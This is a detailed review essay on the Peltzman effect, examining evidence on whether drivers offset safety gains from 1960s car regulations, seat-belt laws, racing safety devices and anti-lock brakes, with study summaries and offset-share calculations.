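People in cars are still 5% safer than before, but 20% more people die outside them. This is why deaths outside the car became the usual test of Peltzman's theory. A seat belt has no direct effect on a pedestrian, so if belts increase pedestrian deaths, they must do so by changing how people drive.

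A 20% rise in crashes is hard to attribute to these devices. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that only 19% of Americans wore their seat belts as late as 1985, and people are unlikely to feel protected by a belt they aren't wearing. Hedlund pointed out that people have to notice a safety measure before they respond to it, and few drivers can have known that their steering column had changed.

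Peltzman's own explanation required a smaller change in driving. He thought the engineers' saving had not appeared partly because people drove more riskily, and partly because buyers wanted safer cars and carmakers would have fitted some of the devices without a law. If they would have fitted half, the rules should have saved only about 100 lives in the example, and 10% more crashes would have cancelled that. Comparing Peltzman's result with the engineers' figure gives an offset share of about 1, but this counts the savings from devices that people would have had anyway as if riskier driving had cancelled them.

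Peltzman (1975) was more cautious about behaviour in a longer study published later the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*. He described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

### Critics and re-estimates, 1976 to 1993

Business Week covered Peltzman's work heavily in June 1975, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), and detailed criticism soon followed. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Such instability is common when there are few observations and the explanatory variables move together. Peltzman had nineteen years of data and six variables, some of which, such as income and speed, rose together after the war. An equation can fit such data well without showing which variable mattered, and its forecasts can be badly wrong once the variables stop moving together.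 The critique also found that Peltzman's cross-sectional comparisons disagreed with his national equations about important factors, and that his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents.

None of this shows that the rules worked. If the equation could not predict how many people would have died without regulation, Peltzman's result was uninformative, and a better forecast might have shown either that the rules reduced deaths or that they did not.

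Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, went further and argued that the rules had saved many lives. Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars, and motorcycling was growing quickly. When more people ride motorcycles, more of them die, however carefully car drivers behave. Robertson allowed for this and dropped some variables that he thought distorted the results. He then found that regulation had reduced deaths, and saw no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars. Pedestrian deaths had not changed. His point about motorcycles is good, because pedestrian deaths alone are a better test of riskier driving than pedestrian and motorcyclist deaths combined.

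Peltzman replied to his critics, and Robertson answered him in *Rejoinder to Peltzman* (1977). In a 2016 interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also said that his critics accepted the theory and disputed only the size of the response. Many economists did, but Robertson thought the theory had no empirical support.

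In the same interview, Peltzman rejected the common belief that he was against seat belts. "I never say you shouldn't wear a seat belt," he said, calling the idea ridiculous. His argument doesn't imply that anyone should go without one, because a belt protects its wearer at any given speed. His theory is about how fast people choose to drive once they have that protection.

Other economists re-estimated the effect of the rules, with widely varying results. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in national data, but the devices' engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data and found little or no offset.

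Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, again found that offsetting behaviour was large enough to matter, though they could not estimate it precisely. They expected the highway policies of the time to reduce deaths only modestly, but those policies included higher speed limits as well as compulsory restraints. Their forecast therefore does not show that drivers would cancel most of the restraints' benefit.

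Their results also depended on the form of the equation, which may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the death rate falls from 8 to 6 in the ten years before a new rule. After another ten years, it will be 4 if it keeps falling by the same amount, or 4.5 if it keeps falling by the same percentage. An actual rate of 4.2 could then mean that the rule raised deaths by 5% or cut them by 7%. Both equations may have fitted the earlier years about equally well.

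National totals were therefore unlikely to settle the question. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* points out that safety rules can save fewer lives than expected for reasons other than riskier driving.

### Seat-belt laws and who chooses to belt up

Laws that required people to wear seat belts made a better test, because American states introduced them at different times. New York's law, the first, took effect in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed one. Researchers could compare states with and without a law in the same year, when drivers had similar cars and lived in the same national economy.

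The early studies had conflicting results. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), cite two that found more deaths among people outside cars after a belt law. Another, from New Jersey, found that accidents became more frequent but less deadly. Many followed one place before and after a single law, so anything else that changed at the time could have distorted the result.

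Studies that measured belt use directly had a different problem, because people are more likely to wear a belt when driving seems dangerous. A state with icy mountain roads may have high belt use and many deaths, and a researcher who simply compares it with a flat, sunny state might conclude that belts increase deaths. Cohen and Einav deliberately reproduced this mistake, then corrected it in two steps. The table shows the change in deaths per mile associated with a 10% increase in belt use, such as a rise from 50% to 55% of people.

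| Method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states with each other | up 1.1% | up 1.6% |
| Compare each state with its own past | down 0.5% | down 1.2% |
| Count only changes in belt use due to laws | down 1.3% | down 0.4% (not statistically significant) |

The simple comparison between states seems to support Peltzman, but it also implies that seat belts endanger the people wearing them. Comparing each state with its own past removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as mountainous terrain. This still doesn't isolate the effect of belts, because people may wear them more, or officials may campaign harder for their use, when deaths in their state are rising.

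So Cohen and Einav first estimated how much each type of law raised belt use. "Primary" enforcement laws, which let police stop a driver just for being unbelted, raised it by about 22 percentage points. "Secondary" enforcement laws, which let police fine only drivers they have stopped for something else, raised it by about 11. Cohen and Einav then related deaths to the belt use that the laws alone would predict, so that drivers who belted up because the roads had become more dangerous could not distort the result.

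This method works only if states did not pass belt laws in response to rising deaths, and if the laws affected deaths only through belt use. The first condition seems reasonable. A government survey of how the laws passed described legislative sessions in which gun control or revenue took priority over belt laws, and Cohen and Einav found no sign that trends in deaths predicted when states passed them. The second condition is less certain, because a publicity campaign accompanying a new law could have made drivers more careful in general and hidden some offsetting behaviour.

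### Deaths outside the car

Cohen and Einav concluded that belt use saved people in cars and had no significant effect on anyone else. They got the same result when they looked only at pedestrians and when they used accident counts from 17 states.

Their estimate does not rule out a modest offset. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.8% fall to a 2% rise in deaths outside cars for each 10% increase in belt use. In a second version of the equation, where belt use adds to or subtracts from the death rate instead of multiplying it, extra deaths outside cars would cancel about 13% of the lives saved inside them. The margin of error for that figure includes zero.

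One of Cohen and Einav's results did not fit the others. When they left out belt use and looked at the laws directly, primary enforcement was associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. The increase disappeared in the second version of the equation, and they could not explain it. Even if the increase was real, the laws saved far more people than they harmed. About 35,000 people a year were dying in cars and about 5,000 outside, so a 9% increase outside would be about 440 deaths. The same laws were associated with a 6% fall in deaths inside cars, or about 2,100 lives saved. The extra deaths outside would have cancelled about a fifth of that gain.

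*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, adding years in which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%, and the main estimates showed no change in deaths outside them. The puzzling 9% increase was no longer statistically significant over the longer period.

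However, when Anderson and his colleagues weighted states by population, tightening a secondary law to a primary one was associated with more deaths among people outside cars in three of four versions. Weighting by population is reasonable because the result then describes the average American instead of the average state. But the team ran many versions, and a few significant results will turn up by chance. A small offset from belt laws remains possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these data.

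The benefit of primary seat belt laws grew over time, from about 5% in the year a law began to between 8 and 9% after four years or more. If drivers had slowly learned how much safer they were and begun to drive faster, the benefit should have shrunk. Rising belt use probably does not explain the growth, since Cohen and Einav had found that use jumped as soon as a law passed and then showed no further effect of time. The growth fits poorly with Wilde's theory that people return to a target level of risk.

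### Why belt laws saved fewer lives than officials forecast

The federal government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. If we treat the government's forecast as the engineering effect, the offset share is between 0.5 and 0.7. Most of the shortfall in lives saved must have a cause other than the riskier driving Peltzman proposed, because drivers who crashed more often would also have killed more people outside their cars, and any such increase was small.

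Cohen and Einav blame the forecast, which officials had based on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes. That differs from belt use observed at the roadside. Another possible reason is that cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law. If the drivers most likely to crash stay unbelted, the law protects many people who were not in much danger. In that case, a further rise in belt use should save more lives when use is already high, because reckless drivers are then starting to wear belts. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and did not find it.

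Maheshri and Winston, who compare three kinds of research on seat belts, draw nearly the opposite lesson. Crash tests and studies of crashed cars mostly find that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while comparisons between states find reductions of around 10% or less. They attribute the difference to bias in the first two kinds, which ignore changes in how people drive. Winston and Maheshri had reason to expect such changes because their 2006 study with Fred Mannering found that drivers appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

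They are right that a study limited to crashes cannot show whether belts cause crashes. For example, Leonard Evans compared belted and unbelted people in the same car and found that belts cut the risk of death by 42%. Everyone in his data had already crashed, so his figure is a good starting point for estimating the engineering effect of belts but a poor guide to their net effect.

The comparison itself is misleading, however, because the percentages measure different things. Maheshri and Winston concede this but don't think it explains the contrast. Most of it has a simple explanation. The larger figures describe how much a belt protects the person who wears it, while the smaller ones describe how much a law reduces deaths across a whole state, where some people already wore belts and others never will. On average about 31% of people wore belts before a law, and a primary law added 22 percentage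 points. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk by 45%, the expected change in deaths is:

(1 − 0.45 × 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.45 × 0.31) = 0.885

This is a fall of 11.5% if nobody drives differently. Anderson and his colleagues observed a fall of between 5.4% and 9%. If riskier driving accounted for the whole difference, the offset share would be 0.2 to 0.5, but it is probably lower for the reasons above.

Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only 2%. But Americans drove more miles in 2023 than in 2000, and many had a smartphone within reach, so the comparison is weak evidence about how belts affect deaths.

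Maheshri and Winston's other objection to the early belt laws is that many people found belts more trouble than the added safety was worth. In a 1984 Gallup poll, nearly two-thirds of the public opposed such laws. This objection does not depend on whether belts changed how people drove.

### Racing drivers

State totals don't show how individuals drive. Motor racing is easier to study because the same drivers compete on the same tracks year after year, and officials keep detailed records of accidents. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied races run by NASCAR, the main stock-car racing organisation in the United States. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), their data covered 1972 to 1993, a period in which the cars became much safer.

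Sobel told Insurance Journal that this let them compare the same drivers, tracks and weather as the cars changed (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007). They found that drivers became more reckless. In a passage that *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010) reproduces, they add that total injuries still fell because the drivers' response was too small to cancel the direct benefit.

Andrew Maness later estimated the size of the response using 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013. When drivers became 10% safer, their recklessness increased by as much as 3.8%. If accidents rise in proportion to recklessness, the risk of injury would fall to 0.9 × 1.038, or 0.934, of its old level. That is a drop of 6.6% instead of 10%, so the added recklessness would offset at most about a third of the safety gain.

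The extra accidents can also hurt people whom the device does not protect. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR's introduction of the HANS device, which keeps a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. According to their summary, reproduced in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), accidents on the track increased, as did the risk to spectators and pit crews. These people are in the same position as pedestrians on an ordinary road. NASCAR was also adopting new barriers and a redesigned car in the early 2000s, so the HANS device may not have been the only cause.

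Formula One drivers seem to have offset the whole safety gain by taking more risks. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimate may be imprecise because there were few drivers and races. The drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them.

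This fits Hoy and Polborn's model better than it fits the evidence from ordinary roads, where people respond little to devices that make crashes less severe. Grand Prix drivers of that period regularly saw colleagues die, so they had good reason to notice when a crash became easier to survive.

Racing drivers also have much more to gain from taking risks. A small gap between two cars can decide a race, and if one driver uses a safer car to attack more aggressively, the others may have to do the same or lose. A commuter who takes similar risks saves a minute or two and may get a speeding ticket, which racing drivers don't have to worry about. The racing results show that people can offset a large part of a safety improvement when they understand it and profit from doing so, but most motorists probably offset less. The results may be a better guide to how a liner captain behaves with a schedule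 to keep.

### Offset shares compared

Few of these researchers calculated an offset share, so the table gives one derived from their figures where possible and otherwise the range their conclusions imply. The studies of the 1960s rules cover much the same events, so the wide spread in their results must come largely from differences in data and method. The table omits Pope and Tollison because they measured accidents and danger to bystanders, not total harm.

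| Study | Safety measure | Offset share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | 1960s car rules | About 1 | Forecast from national data; includes devices that buyers would have had anyway |
| Robertson | 1960s car rules | About 0 | Peltzman's model, adjusted for motorcycles |
| Crandall and Graham | 1960s car rules | Above 0, well below 1 | New estimates from national data |
| Garbacz | 1960s car rules | About 0 | Peltzman's model with richer data |
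| Chirinko and Harper | Car safety rules | Above 0, imprecise | New model of road deaths |
| Cohen and Einav | Belt laws, 1983–97 | About 0.1, possibly 0 | Extra deaths outside cars compared with lives saved inside |
| Anderson and colleagues | Primary belt laws, 1983–2019 | At most 0.2 to 0.5 | Fall in deaths inside cars compared with an expected 11.5% |
| Sobel and Nesbit | NASCAR, 1972–93 | Between 0 and 1 | More reckless driving, but fewer injuries |
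| Maness | NASCAR, 1994–2013 | Up to about 0.3 | 3.8% more recklessness for a 10% gain in safety |
| Potter | Formula One, 1963–73 | About 1 | No average change in driver casualties |

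## Anti-lock brakes

Drivers can feel the difference that anti-lock brakes (ABS) make when they brake hard on a wet road. By Hedlund and Elvik's rules of thumb, we would expect drivers to respond to ABS by changing how they drive. Researchers in Munich tested ABS in a randomised trial, which nobody had been able to do for lamps, radar or belt laws.

### Wet, dry and loose surfaces

In an emergency, many drivers press the brake pedal so hard that the wheels stop turning and the tyres slide. The car goes straight on however the driver steers if the front wheels lock, and it can spin if the rear wheels lock. ABS detects when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal firmly, and can steer at the same time.

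In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Kahane and Dang (2009) evaluated ABS for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They describe tests in Ohio between 1988 and 1991, in which expert drivers made panic stops with the system on and then off. With four-wheel ABS on, the car stayed straight in all 494 straight-line stops. The effect on stopping distance was less consistent.

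| Surface | Typical change in stopping distance with ABS |
|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 5% shorter |
| Wet asphalt or concrete | 14% shorter |
| Wet epoxy, about as slippery as ice | 10% shorter |
| Wet road sealant | 43% shorter |
| Gravel | 28% longer |

ABS mainly helps the driver keep control of the car. It hardly shortens the stop on an ordinary dry road, and on gravel or loose snow a car stops sooner with its wheels locked than with ABS, because locked wheels push up a heap of stones or snow in front of them.

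In 1986 Langwieder estimated from German crash records that fitting ABS to every car would prevent 10 to 15% of crashes involving injury or heavy damage. The cars in those records did not have ABS, so the estimate covers only the engineering effect, not any change in how people would drive with it. It is the usual benchmark for later results.

### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

People who choose to buy ABS may differ from people who don't, which makes their crash rates hard to compare. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without ABS. They were testing a prediction of Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run.

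They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups' crash rates did not differ overall, but the groups had different types of crash. The crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it seemed to prevent, so he concludes that it probably reduced harm overall.

In 1985 and 1986 Aschenbrenner and Biehl measured how the drivers accelerated, how they behaved at the wheel and what they thought of the brakes. They identified six ways drivers compensated for ABS. For example, some felt safer and paid less attention, and some overestimated how much the brakes would protect them in certain conditions.

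The trial is good evidence that professional drivers can offset much of the benefit of better brakes, but weaker evidence that they offset all of it. The difference in crash rates was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it might not have been distinguishable from a modest improvement either. With two equal fleets, it takes about 1,400 crashes in total to distinguish a 10% difference from chance, and nearly 40,000 to distinguish a 2% difference. Evans thinks the Munich data were not precise enough to detect a reduction of 2%. The German forecast also concerned serious crashes, which could have fallen even if the total did not change. Aschenbrenner and Biehl recorded the drivers' behaviour at least two years after the accidents it is meant to explain.

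For the Norwegian study *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), researchers filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front at significantly shorter time gaps than taxis without it. They did not go faster, but the traffic may have been too dense for drivers to choose their speed. Drivers of taxis with ABS also changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, but other differences between the drivers or the cars could account for that.

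The Norwegian researchers had expected drivers to respond more to a device that prevents accidents than to one that only reduces injuries. Their findings supported this, since taxi drivers with ABS followed other vehicles more closely and the researchers saw no comparable response to airbags. ABS does little to make up for the shorter gap on a dry road, where it shortens the stop by only about a twentieth and does not reduce the driver's reaction time. However, the taxis were not randomly assigned, so the drivers with ABS may have been people who followed closely anyway.

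### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

General Motors made ABS standard on most of its American cars in 1991 and 1992. In 1991 Congress also told the road safety agency to consider whether to require ABS in new cars. By 1994 enough cars with ABS were on the road for the agency to count their crashes.

In his analysis that year, Kahane compared each car's last two model years without ABS with its first two with it. He used collisions between vehicles on dry roads as a baseline to adjust for differences in the number of cars and how far people drove them, because ABS seemed to have little effect on those collisions.

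| Fatal crashes, 1989–93 | Cars without ABS | Cars with ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | 431 | 463 |
| Collisions with other vehicles on dry roads | 1,021 | 858 |
| First row divided by second | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The ratio was 28% higher for cars with ABS. These cars were more likely to roll over or hit something beside the road, especially sideways. By the same method, fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell 24%, and fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains fell 27%, but the increase in rollovers and roadside collisions nearly cancelled these reductions.

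Farmer and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found the same thing in crashes from 1993 to 1995. Their study, which the institute issued in 1996 and a journal published in 1997, also put the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes at 28%. Cars with ABS were more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants and less likely to be in crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in cars without ABS, but their overall involvement in fatal crashes hardly changed.

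This is the reverse of what Peltzman claimed to find for the 1960s rules. It doesn't refute him, because brakes, unlike padded dashboards, protect pedestrians directly. For the same reason, deaths outside the car, the usual test of offsetting behaviour for seat belts, can't establish whether ABS leads drivers to take more risks.

Data on less serious crashes showed a similar pattern. Evans compared the 1991 and 1992 versions of seven General Motors models, the first without ABS and the second with it, in five states. The cars with ABS had about 10% fewer crashes on wet roads relative to dry ones, but the share of their crashes that were rollovers was 39% higher. Evans worked for General Motors, which had little reason to welcome the rollover finding. If a fifth of all crashes happen on wet roads and ABS makes no difference on dry ones, a 10% cut in wet-road crashes prevents only 2% of all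 crashes.

Some of the benefit of ABS was lost without anyone driving more riskily. Evans estimated that on wet roads, a car with ABS was 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The car with ABS probably stopped faster than the driver behind could. This loss should shrink as more cars get ABS.

Insurance records were no more encouraging. In Canada, owners of cars with ABS made 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost was almost the same. In 1996 the US government shelved the idea of requiring ABS on ordinary cars.

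### Drivers in Washington State and Britain

The studies of crash records compared cars but had little information about the drivers. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, during which 270 of them switched from a car without ABS to one with it. Drivers who seemed more concerned about safety were more likely to switch, so the researchers estimated the choice of car and the risk of a crash together to avoid mistaking the effect of drivers' caution for the effect of the brakes.

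They found that neither ABS nor airbags had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Because laboratory tests indicated that the devices should help, they inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety "for speedier trips". Mannering told Purdue News (*Study*, 2006) that he took special care not to tailgate in his 1969 MG sports car because it lacked the safety technology of his newer car.

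The data are too weak to support this inference. For a driver with a 2% chance of a collision in a given year, Winston and his colleagues' best estimate is that ABS would raise that chance by about a quarter, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a two-thirds reduction to a nearly fourfold increase. A 10% or 15% improvement is well within that range, so the result is about as compatible with no offset as with complete offset. The sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The researchers had no record of how fast anyone drove, so they were guessing that drivers made faster trips.

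A British survey, Broughton and Baughan's *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (2000), covered more accidents. Broughton and Baughan sent questionnaires to 80,000 owners of fairly new cars and received about 21,000 usable replies, which described 1,684 accidents in the previous year. Drivers with ABS reported about 10% fewer accidents than those without it, but they also drove further, in cars with bigger engines, and were more often middle-aged men. After allowing for differences in the drivers, their mileage and their cars, Broughton and Baughan found only 3% fewer accidents.

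| Drivers | Change in accidents with ABS | 90% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Men up to 55 | down 16% | down 28% to down 1% |
| Older men | up 10% | down 11% to up 36% |
| Women | up 18% | down 1% to up 40% |
| Everyone | down 3% | down 12% to up 7% |

The overall figure is not statistically different from zero or from the low end of the German forecast. The survey relied on what owners remembered and chose to admit, and about three-quarters of them did not give usable replies. It also could not include drivers who had died, so it provides little evidence about the fatal run-off-road crashes that worried the Americans.

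More surprisingly, younger men were the only group that clearly benefited from ABS, even though they are the drivers one would most expect to respond to it by taking more risks. Broughton and Baughan suggest that younger men may press the brake pedal harder, respond better to the feel of the system, or notice an emergency sooner.

### Pumping the pedal and steering off the road

These suggestions are a different kind of explanation, in which people drive much as before but use the brakes badly when something goes wrong. American drivers had learned to pump the pedal on a slippery road to keep the wheels from locking. In a car with ABS, pumping defeats the system and can lengthen the stop. ABS also makes a noise and shakes the pedal while it works, and a driver who does not expect this may take a foot off the brake.

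Drivers with ABS could also get into trouble by steering. When someone brakes in panic and steers sharply in a car without ABS, the front wheels usually lock and the car slides straight ahead. With ABS, the car turns and may leave the road. If the driver is still braking when the car reaches a gravel shoulder, it will also take longer to stop than it would without ABS.

Misuse and offsetting behaviour can produce the same crash statistics, but drivers who offset a safety gain change how they drive in normal traffic, while those who misuse the brakes do so in an emergency. To tell the two apart, researchers can look for differences in speeds and following distances, and compare drivers who understand ABS with those who don't. Drivers who understand ABS have more reason to rely on it, but are less likely to misuse it by pumping the brakes.

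Many drivers knew little about ABS. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes a national telephone survey in which 18% of drivers did not know whether their own car had ABS. Of those who did have it, 65% had received no instruction on its benefits before using it. Many people misinterpreted the shaking of the brake pedal. Some owners also trusted the system too much and thought, for example, that it let them follow other cars more closely.

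In Britain, drivers of cars with ABS reported fewer accidents the more they knew about the system. Younger men who knew nothing about ABS had about as many accidents as similar men without it, while those who knew something had fewer. The best-informed women had about as many accidents as women without ABS, and the rest had more. This supports the misuse explanation, although people who take an interest in how their brakes work may be better drivers for other reasons. The explanation is also incomplete, because even the best-informed older men tended to report more accidents with ABS than without.

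Tests of drivers in staged emergencies supported the misuse explanation less than one might expect. Researchers for the American agency had people drive on a test track for 15 minutes, supposedly to record normal driving, and then pushed a foam car into their path. Many drivers braked and steered at once, and some steered too much, but few left the road as a result. Tests in a driving simulator gave the same result. On wet pavement, drivers with ABS crashed significantly less often than drivers without it.

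On dry pavement, 69% of the drivers did not press the pedal hard enough to lock the wheels or trigger ABS, so the type of brakes made no difference for them. This may be the most useful result, and it fits neither explanation. A forecast of ABS's benefit that assumes hard braking in every emergency will be too high even if nobody drives faster or pumps the pedal.

### Whether drivers went faster

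Evans thought ABS must raise average speeds somewhat. He had asked a few hundred acquaintances and audience members how the brakes affected their driving. None was confident of ever having driven more slowly because of ABS, while many were sure that they sometimes drove faster. If some people speed up and nobody slows down, the average must rise. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show whether the rise is large enough to matter.

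He also described how people could learn to go faster without knowing anything about ABS. A driver who brakes hard on snow in a car without ABS may skid, get a fright and take more care next time. With ABS, the same driver stops under control and has no reason to slow down afterwards. This answers the objection that people cannot adapt to a device they do not understand.

A Canadian experiment gives this some support. Smiley and Rochford had 80 people drive on a closed course, half of them with ABS. Drivers who had practised emergency stops with ABS then drove faster, on both wet and dry surfaces. Drivers who had only heard its benefits explained did not go significantly faster than people with ordinary brakes. However, the practice lasted half an hour, which is more emergency braking than most car owners do in years.

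Evidence from public roads is more limited. In Oregon, Evans found that owners of cars with ABS had 18% more speeding convictions, relative to other driving offences, than owners of the previous year's models. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because people drive newer cars differently whatever brakes they have.

In a larger study, the agency's researchers set up cameras and laser speed guns on bridges over four Ohio highways, recorded 7,464 vehicles, and used the licence plates to find out which had ABS. Vehicles with ABS averaged 69.9 miles an hour and the others 69.5, a difference unlikely to arise by chance in a sample this large. But people drove newer cars faster, and newer cars were more likely to have ABS. Once the researchers allowed for the car's age, the site and the weather, they found no significant effect of ABS on speed, on wet roads or dry.

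Mazzae and colleagues' conclusion that drivers were not adapting to ABS in the real world is too strong, because they observed only divided highways, all but one of them straight, in daylight and mostly when it was not raining. Their data would not include a driver who takes a wet bend on a country road too fast because of ABS, and one would expect cars to run off such roads. They also did not measure following distances, which is where the Norwegian taxis differed.

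NHTSA also lent drivers instrumented cars for two months, one with ABS and one without, to compare how each person drove in the two cars. Kahane and Dang report that this kind of tracking produced little or no evidence of more aggressive driving. Two months may be too short to capture a slow change in habits, but it is longer than the Canadian drivers had.

None of these methods would detect extra journeys that people make because they have ABS. Evans had heard drivers say, "I would not have gone out if I did not have ABS." If such drivers are as safe per mile as before but drive on more icy days, they have used the safety gain to take on more exposure, much as the mine owners did. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

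### Why the anomaly shrank

In 1995 the American government, carmakers and insurers began a campaign to teach people how to use ABS, with the slogan "Stomp, stay, and steer". It told drivers not to pump the pedal and not to be alarmed by the noise. It also told them not to take bends faster or follow more closely because they had ABS.

In a second study in 2001, Farmer looked at the same model years of the same cars as before, but in crashes from 1996 to 1998, and no longer found a significant increase in run-off-road crashes. Because the cars were the same, better ABS hardware could not explain the change.

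Harless and Hoffer reported in 2002 that the early problem was almost entirely confined to drinking drivers. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers in cars with ABS were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers were in 11% fewer. By 1996 to 1998 the excess among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer suggested that these drivers had been especially slow to learn how to use the brakes. Reckless people exploiting a new device could also explain why the excess was greatest among young drinkers and those with a record of risky driving, but not easily why it disappeared after two or three years.

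Kahane and Dang studied the question again with a much larger set of crashes, from 1995 to 2007, and still found an increase, though a smaller one. Fatal run-off-road crashes were 9% more common in cars with ABS, and 34% more common on wet, snowy or icy roads. On those roads the increase was nearly the same for drivers who had been drinking (26%) and those who had not (23%). Recent models did no better than older ones. When General Motors dropped ABS from some models after 2000, those models apparently ran off the road less.

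Better-informed drivers, the usual explanation for the fall from 28% to 9%, probably account for only part of it. The early increase was about equally large on dry, wet and icy roads, but the later one was 4% on dry roads and 34% on slippery ones. Almost all of the improvement therefore seems to have happened on dry roads, where ABS seldom activates, although learning how to use it should have helped most on slippery roads.

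Chance may explain some of this. The agency's early figure came from fewer than 900 run-off-road crashes, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 50%. The figures for each type of road surface must have been even less certain. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, since Farmer and colleagues also found 28%, in mostly later crashes.

One version of offsetting behaviour could also explain why the anomaly shrank. New owners may have expected ABS to shorten every stop and hold the car on every bend, and driven accordingly. As they learned its limits, from the campaign or from a fright, they would have slowed down again, on dry roads as well as wet. Wilde gives a similar account of Sweden's change to driving on the right. So although the decline is evidence against a steady growth in risk-taking, it does not by itself show that drivers had only been misusing the brake pedal.

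The increase that remained on slippery roads may have a physical cause. A tyre has limited grip, and hard braking on a wet road uses up most of it. ABS still lets the driver steer, but even a moderate turn can then make the car slide sideways. This would explain why sideways impacts with trees and poles increased most, by 85% in fatal crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads. Kahane and Dang offer this only as a possibility and admit they have no convincing explanation. If it is right, even sober, careful drivers who use the brakes as instructed can come off the road. Electronic stability control, a later system that corrects such slides automatically, made the question much less urgent in practice.

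### How much of the gain was lost

From 1995 to 2007, ABS cut fatal car crashes by about 1%, with a 90% confidence interval from a 2% increase to a 4% reduction. It cut all crashes by 6% and non-fatal injury crashes by about the same. On slippery roads, drivers with ABS caused 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles. The table compares the main results with the German forecast.

| Result | Observed fall in crashes | Offset share if ABS should have prevented 10% | 15% |
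|---|---|---|---|
| Munich taxis, all crashes | about 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| British survey, all accidents | 3% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| American cars, all crashes | 6% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| American light trucks and vans, all crashes | 8% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| American cars, fatal crashes | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The forecast was for crashes with injuries or heavy damage, so the American figure of 6% is probably the fairest comparison. It suggests that about half of the expected gain was lost. For fatal crashes, nearly all of the gain was lost. Many cars got airbags at about the same time as ABS, so a simple count wrongly attributes some of the lives saved by airbags to ABS. Adjusting for airbags reduced the apparent fall in fatal crashes, excluding types that ABS should not affect, from nearly 3% to about 1%.

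Run-off-road crashes account for little of the shortfall, though they attracted most of the attention. They made up about a quarter of fatal crashes among cars without ABS, so a 9% increase in them adds about 2% to the total. Without that increase, ABS would have cut fatal crashes by about 3%, still far short of 10%. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from crashes that ABS was expected to prevent but didn't.

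Faster driving is probably not the main reason, because ABS helped most in collisions with other cars on slippery roads. Drivers who went faster or followed more closely because of ABS should have lost much of its benefit in those collisions. The Ohio study also found no reliable difference in speed. An overly high forecast explains more, because many drivers never brake hard enough to trigger ABS, and others crash without braking at all.

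Offsetting behaviour probably explains a minor part of the loss among ordinary motorists, though its share could be larger than it appears from the speed data if they also followed other cars more closely or made extra trips in bad weather. It may explain most of the loss among the Munich taxi drivers. They drove all day, so they had far more chances than private motorists to learn what the brakes could do, and they could earn more by saving time.

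## Stability control, automatic braking and partial automation

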